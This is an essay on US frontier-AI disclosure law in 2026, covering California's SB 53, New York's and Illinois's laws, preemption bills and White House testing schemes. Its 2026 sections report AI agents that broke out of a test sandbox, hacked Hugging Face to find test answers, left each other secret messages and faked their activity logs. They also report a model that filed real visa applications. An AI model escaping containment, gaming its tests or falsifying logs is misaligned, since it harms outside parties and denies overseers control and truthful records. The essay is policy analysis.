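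California's SB 53 had several advantages over Colorado's law. It covers a handful of very rich companies, while Colorado's law reached banks, employers and hospitals across the state. Newsom signed SB 53 willingly, and it took effect three months later. Opponents of Colorado's law used the more than two years between its signing and its start date to fight it. New York's RAISE Act is more exposed to such opposition than SB 53, with just over a year between Hochul's first signature and its start date.

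The administration continued to use Colorado as its example after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 cited the 2024 law. Officials may not have found another state law that fitted their complaint about ideological bias as closely.

### The Commerce Clause argument

The task force would have to rely on other arguments against the frontier laws, such as ones based on the First Amendment or the Commerce Clause. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have long inferred from it that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

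The administration argues that developers train a model once and offer it everywhere. A company cannot easily write one safety framework for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the country. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

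This argument is hard to win under current case law. Courts are strictest with state laws that favour local companies over outsiders, and SB 53 does the reverse if anything, since most of the companies it covers have their headquarters in California. When a law treats local and outside companies alike, judges follow *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold it unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can write a framework and report incidents at little cost.

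The Supreme Court also weakened the complaint that one state was governing the rest. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raised nearly all the pork sold there. The justices rejected a rule that would have made state laws almost automatically invalid if they changed how companies operate in other states. California can therefore probably require AI developers that do business there to publish safety plans, even if they are based in other states.

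The challengers' best target may be the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. These can cover models that a company runs only on its own computers in another state and has never offered to Californians. The challengers' case would also be stronger if states imposed contradictory duties. So far they have not, and a developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for incident reports by meeting New York's.

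### The price of preemption in Congress

In March 2026, the administration recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI and stop states from regulating its development. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. In his December order, Trump had already told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety. That exception applies only to the proposal for Congress and does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

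In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would impose federal duties and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use or deploy one.

The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks on much the same subjects as California's SB 53 does. It uses that law's revenue threshold to define a large developer and its casualty and damage thresholds to define a catastrophic risk.

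The penalties are much heavier than California's. Roll Call gives the maximum as $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that was 30 days late in publishing its framework could therefore have faced

30 days × $1 million per day = $30 million,

compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, but the report describes tests carried out during development. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could preempt all three laws. Trahan's office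 also expected the draft to preempt a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the bill from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its federal duties were too weak to justify displacing state laws.

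The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it in its current form. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That assessment seems right if the aim is disclosure that lasts. A president could not revoke the federal duties alone, and enforcement by state attorneys general would give some protection if federal officials lost interest. The drawback is that states could not add what Congress had left out for at least three years, and Congress has been much slower than states to pass AI laws.

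A Senate draft reported in September went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would have overridden state laws, given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had included a duty of care but no power to block a release in advance. In little more than a year, supporters of preemption in Congress had gone from offering nothing in return to discussing stricter rules than SB 1047's.

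The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also preempt state laws in exchange for federal disclosure requirements. House proposals in November would instead set minimum federal duties and leave stricter state laws in place, which would answer Carson's main objection but give companies less of the uniformity they want.

Many state officials would welcome some kind of federal AI law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). But a few days later, News From The States reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

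None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats won control of in November. Preemption is still possible, since three of the six House members who released the June draft were Democrats. But Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, so a law would probably have to include preemption to satisfy him and federal duties that Democrats could defend to their own states.

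### Money on both sides

Companies and advocacy groups have spent heavily on this fight. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes estimate of $150 million in late 2025. Leading the Future, the political fund that had lobbied Hochul over the RAISE Act, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns for a single national policy. On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on donors concerned about AI safety, supports state laws because it expects states to act faster than Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

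Some of the money is spent on pressuring individual legislators. In the week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The industry's spending did not secure preemption in 2025, when many Republicans also opposed it. It may have had more influence in Albany, where a company needed to persuade only the governor.

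### State clauses that accept federal standards

The three states with frontier laws have also prepared for a federal law. Each statute lets a developer meet some of its state duties by following a federal standard instead, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A state agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow that standard.

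In California and New York, the clause covers only reports of critical safety incidents. If Congress required incident reports within 48 hours, for example, a developer could send them to the federal government and stop filing separately with the states, provided both states accepted the federal rule. It would still have to publish its safety framework under each state's law. Illinois would also accept equivalent federal rules on safety frameworks and mandatory audits.

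These clauses could help state laws survive if Congress passed a disclosure law that didn't address them, because a company would find it harder to argue that the state and federal duties conflicted. They would not save a state law that Congress expressly preempted. The clauses also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since a good federal standard could replace much of the duplicate reporting without any state amending its law.

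Under all three laws, a developer that chooses to follow a federal standard and then breaks it also violates state law. If Congress created a reporting duty and a later president told officials not to enforce it, California could still fine a company that had chosen to report under the federal rule and then stopped.

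## 2026: California's law in its first year, and Illinois adds audits

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and neither Congress nor a court has displaced it. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, citing the company's published documents. That summer, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked another company, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. The state sued OpenAI in November under two much older statutes. Illinois, meanwhile, passed a law requiring the independent audits that California and New York had dropped.

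### Frameworks and the first alleged violation

The major developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53 made them enforceable. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons. Such assessments can show that a company has changed its promises, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether staff are keeping the remaining ones.

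On 10 February, less than six weeks after the law took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not following its own safety framework. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the accusation, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

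The dispute was therefore about how to read a framework that OpenAI had written itself. But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published that framework and the model's risk level. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53, and he does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What reaches the emergency office

Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential online portal, described in the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use the portal, but the office only has to review the developers' reports.

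Large developers use the same portal to send their summaries of risks from internal use. If the five companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted in 2025 all followed the default quarterly schedule, the office would have received

5 companies × 3 quarters = 15 summaries

by the end of September 2026. The real number could be lower, because each company may choose another reasonable schedule. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, also warns that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, it has a reason to carry out fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 partly guards against this by making large developers follow a framework that covers internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

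The office does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received, and journalists cannot obtain the reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the public records law. The office's first annual report, due from January 2027, must cover the incidents the office has reviewed but not the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies sent those.

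Legislators have little more information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). That was fair for the confidential reports but too broad for the whole law, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. SB 53 expressly lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, but the clause does not mention the internal-use summaries.

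### The attack on Hugging Face

A main subject of that hearing was an attack on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to measure how well its models could hack. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and others on a more capable unreleased one.

For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the agents in a "sandbox", an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

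The main events were:

- **May 2026:** OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents.
- **9 to 13 July:** the agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible.
- **10 August:** California legislators question OpenAI, Anthropic and state officials.
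- **Late August:** two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish a report on the agents' behaviour.
- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI.

The figure of 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face and is quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing. The attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days, according to the state's lawsuit. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

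John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the company had found no evidence that the agents had obtained OpenAI customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. He said OpenAI had stopped the tests, deactivated the unreleased model and redesigned its testing environment.

Other developers had similar problems. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta also disclosed a breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

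### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the law's four kinds of incident clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The background paper legislators received for the hearing omitted this kind and listed only incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage as those companies had to report.

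Arnold and Llerena examined the deception category in July and found it unclear whether the attack met all its conditions:

| Condition | Was it met? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Unclear in July, much more likely after METR's report |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably yes |
| The way it happened showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

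On deception, Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow testified before that report came out, and the office does not appear to have changed its view since.

SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

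Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy, because the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial harm. They also noted that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential for harm. Even so, 700 agents had joined an attack on another company without being told to, which is some evidence that a worse attack had become more likely. The office's reading was therefore defensible in early August, but by September a cautious lawyer might well have advised OpenAI to file a report.

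If the attack did qualify, the deadline passed before Snow testified. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the 15-day deadline would have been 5 August at the latest. No public document shows that it filed a report. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this does not establish that it reported under SB 53. Lindsay told the hearing that he could not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident until OpenAI finished investigating.

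A report might not have told the state much anyway. It has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI disclosed more than that in its voluntary announcement, but Arnold and Llerena list many questions the announcement left open, such as how long the company took to notice the breach and whether it had seen earlier warnings.

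The 15-day deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report later than a careful one and still meet the deadline.

### Calls to tighten the law

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right. The bill counted a model acting without a user's request as a possible safety incident, so the state would not have had to show deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that, much as it could dispute the catastrophic-risk condition in SB 53.

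A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law does require a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. But the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, where the July attack exposed the problem. The department also stopped taking comments on 1 June, before the attack.

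The review could still address a weakness that Anthropic's Kyla Guru raised at the hearing. One of the models in Anthropic's three incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models. Guru asked whether the compute threshold was still at the right level.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, publicly asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements. Mandatory monitoring would reduce the advantage that SB 53 gives to companies that discover incidents late.

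Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said smaller competitors might struggle with costs that OpenAI could absorb. California could largely avoid this by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, though they would still favour OpenAI over a rival just above the revenue threshold. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to want every large developer to bear similar costs, because it said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

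Arnold and Llerena propose a different change, which would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, without waiting for proof of deception or harm. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and complying would take little work because the reports are short. But people could also dispute what counts as "unexpected", so Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to refine the definition through rules. California did not give its emergency office a general power to do this.

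### California's lawsuit

After the attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

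In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet ruled on:

- OpenAI misled the public and its customers about its safeguards and about how closely it monitored its tests.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.
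- It did not follow its own internal policies.
- Its agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information, and OpenAI's own critical systems.
- It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company responded to his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

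OpenAI had described its conduct very differently at the August hearing, where Lindsay said it wanted to be transparent and did not want to "mark our own homework". It had hired the security firm CrowdStrike and given METR and Redwood Research access to study the agents' behaviour. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a great deal about one attack while resisting demands for records of 80 other incidents.

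The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations mention SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. Two of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which forbids large developers to break their published frameworks or make misleading statements about following them. To use SB 53, though, he would have to show that the policies he says OpenAI ignored were part of its published framework, or that its statements concerned catastrophic risk or the framework.

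The older laws also suit Bonta's purpose better. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but SB 53 lets the state seek only fines for these violations, up to $1 million each. To get that order, he does not need to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident.

The case therefore provides little evidence about whether California can enforce SB 53, but it suggests that subpoenas can produce information that the law's reporting duty does not. The public learned of the 80 losses of control from Bonta's investigation. Under SB 53, the emergency office has no comparable power to demand more than a developer chooses to put in its report.

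### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents began hacking on the open internet. Like the California and New York laws, it requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. It also requires independent audits, which SB 1047 would have done in California from 2026.

The events of 2026 strengthened the case for audits. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked which safeguards were in place and judged whether the framework was too vague to apply. The Midas Project had to infer both from published documents.

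The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows what can go wrong when outside review is voluntary. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They still uncovered the secret messages and the faked logs, but they could not establish what OpenAI knew and when, which mattered most for judging its responsibility.

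Compulsory audits will improve on this only if developers cannot set similar limits. An auditor that a company pays and can replace may also hesitate to criticize it. Few organisations can do this work, and one of them, METR, already studies models for several of the companies that need auditors.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that passing SB 1047 would have let California start setting up mandatory audits earlier. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That is roughly the time between Newsom's veto and the Illinois law.

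Illinois did not fix the problem with incident reports. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the Hugging Face attack would have raised the same doubts under Illinois or New York law. They also criticized limits on sharing what companies tell a state about internal use, saying that this information is much less useful if it stays "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

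Audits in Illinois could nevertheless help California enforce its own law. A developer will probably use much the same framework in both states. If an auditor found that the developer had broken that framework, the finding would also be evidence of a violation of SB 53, provided that California's Attorney General could obtain it.

Other states may follow. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. There is less agreement about audits. Legislators in both California and New York removed audit requirements from their bills before passing them.

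### How Carnegie and AEI judge the state laws

Two think tanks reviewed these laws in autumn 2026, and both supported compulsory disclosure as a first step. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He says this transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments.

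The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace then published *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in November. They value SB 53 mainly for the evidence it could give policymakers, who might otherwise regulate too early and entrench bad rules, or too late and leave the public exposed. By this reasoning, the law has to produce useful information to be worth having. Bailey's argument is about which kind of rule suits a fast-changing technology, so it could support SB 53 even if officials learned little from the disclosures.

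By that standard, the first year was disappointing. The best information about the Hugging Face attack came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary announcement, researchers OpenAI had invited, and Bonta's subpoenas. The Carnegie report says the state needs to receive enough information about serious incidents and develop stronger independent evaluation. It also recommends that California prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make models improve much faster than an annual review can follow.

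Carnegie describes the approach behind SB 53 as letting government bodies verify what companies tell them. That description fits the 2025 expert report that inspired the law better than the law itself, because legislators removed the audits and gave the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect developers. Several contributors to Carnegie's report also have ties to the organisations they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. They worked on Carnegie's report before changing jobs, and its criticism of incident reporting is unflattering to the office and inconvenient for the companies.

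## 2026: Washington asks for voluntary disclosure

While California was trying out its new law, the Trump administration began looking for its own ways to learn what AI companies were building. Officials signed testing agreements with more developers, designed a voluntary scheme for early access to models, and persuaded six companies to promise better internal controls. They did not bring back the reporting duties the administration had cancelled in January 2025. In October 2026 they called incident reporting an obligation, but they announced no penalty for failing to report.

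### From Mythos to the June order

Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said that officials might want future models of this kind "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that was much stricter than the 2023 order, which let companies release a model regardless of its test results.

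By May the plan was voluntary. According to The Washington Times (2026), a draft order would have invited companies to let the government test new models for 90 days before public launch. The industry reportedly feared that this would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own safety tests. The newspaper cites reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it.

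Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day window, without a ceremony. The reported dispute was therefore mostly about how long a voluntary test should last. Hassett's idea of requiring proof of safety had apparently already been dropped.

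The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", not when it releases the model to the public. If those partners get a model 45 days before everyone else, the government could have it

30 + 45 = 75 days

before the public launch.

### What the June order lets companies share

The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), tells officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a framework under which developers could:

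- ask whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it;
- help to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence does not mention reporting, so it would not stop officials from requiring reports under another law, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA).

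Testing a model's abilities is a more direct way to find dangerous models than counting the operations used to train it. An excellent hacking model built with little computing power would be below the 2023 order's threshold but could be covered in 2026. However, the developer has to bring the model to the government first. The test also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

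Models that a company never releases are another gap. The 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so a model used only by the developer's staff has no date to count from. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

The public learns little from this scheme. On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies over small and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, whose affiliated foundation had sued for records about the 2023 order. The coalition's request was reasonable, since officials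 could describe the procedure without revealing the classified test or any company's secrets.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how many procedures it creates, including the NSA's tests and a government-run review period. A later president who wanted compulsory testing could use those procedures, but would still need legal authority to make companies take part.

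The administration also showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing system. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to CSIS. The threat of such action gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but it may also make them reluctant to disclose problems voluntarily.

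### The CAISI testing agreements

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed testing agreements in 2024. Meta, one of the large developers covered by California's SB 53, was not among the five companies.

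CAISI focuses on risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so its tests cover more dangers than the June order does. The 2024 agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

CAISI and the companies decide together what to publish. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but no mandate requires it to do so for later models. A company that ended its agreement would lose free testing and perhaps some goodwill in Washington, but it would owe no fine, and the agreement would give the government no right to see its next model.

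### The October demand for incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, it found and used the real one, as Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of the applications.

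The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that Trump had announced days earlier, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents and fix the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

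The demand looks more like strong political pressure than a reporting mandate. The task force held its first formal meeting a week later and did not discuss any new laws or rules there, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system through which companies could warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, three federal agencies published guidance, also voluntary, on handling incidents during training. Officials do not appear to have used the DPA's survey power, which could have given the demand legal force.

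*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software vendor Emergent. That could encourage more reporting, although leniency from federal agencies would not by itself protect companies from a state attorney general.

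### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted its two pages, one of them for signatures, on his social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and releasing frontier models should have:

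1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

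The reports therefore go to a company's own directors. None of the four commitments requires a company to send an audit to the government or publish it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). But if a large developer wrote these commitments into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could fine the company for breaking them.

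The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies again and the White House announced some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

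Companies have promised to announce only the plan for technical controls, so it may be all the public sees. The auditors have no set date to finish their work, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Even so, the promise to hire auditors is notable because legislators in California and New York had dropped compulsory audits. Six of the richest companies in the industry have agreed to find auditors within four weeks, which weakens the complaint that there are too few qualified auditors, at least for these companies. However, they can choose what their auditors examine.

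### Compared with the 2023 order

The table compares these arrangements with section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order.

| | Section 4.2 (2023) | June 2026 order | CAISI agreements | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every company developing or planning a model above the compute threshold, and every owner of a large cluster | Developers that volunteer a model with advanced cyber abilities | Five companies | Six companies |
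| What they disclose | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, red-team results, clusters | The model itself | Early versions of models | Results of internal checks and outside audits |
| To whom | The federal government, in confidence | The federal government, in confidence | CAISI, which may publish results | The company's board |
| How often | "On an ongoing basis"; BIS proposed quarterly reports | Once per model, before partners receive it | Around each major release | No schedule for audits |
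| Penalty for silence | Under the DPA, up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilfully withholding information | None | None | None stated |

The most important difference is coverage. The 2023 order required companies to report large training runs even if they had never had contact with the government. In 2026 officials can learn a great deal about the companies that cooperate, but they may not notice a developer that does not cooperate until it releases a model or something goes wrong. The new arrangements also give the government no regular information on computing clusters or planned training.

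### Richer information, or information that can stop

Officials can learn more from voluntary testing than from a written report, because CAISI can run tests that a company has skipped and ask its engineers about anything strange. Voluntary agreements are also quick to make. CAISI signed up three more developers within weeks of Mythos's release, whereas BIS never finished its reporting rule.

But this information is richer because officials can use the model, not because the company volunteered it. The DPA's survey power extends to inspecting a company's records and property, so a president could try to make developers submit models for testing. Developers might well challenge that in court, and a reluctant company could make testing slow and unproductive, so the government benefits from cooperation even where it has the power to compel.

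The main weakness of voluntary access is that a company has the strongest reason to withhold a model when officials most need to see it. For example, a developer's own tests might show that its new model is alarmingly good at hacking, just as a rival is about to release a similar one. The developer could lose its lead during a 30-day government test, and the test might lead to export restrictions. The June order lets the developer skip the test without giving a reason. The government can also withdraw, since a president can revoke the order and CAISI can end its agreements.

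Companies voluntarily disclosed some bad news in 2026. Anthropic, for example, reported the visa applications itself, but its model had filed the first one in May and the State Department did not hear about it until October. Anthropic may have discovered the problem late, but the task force still warned all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack first, so OpenAI probably could not have kept it secret for long.

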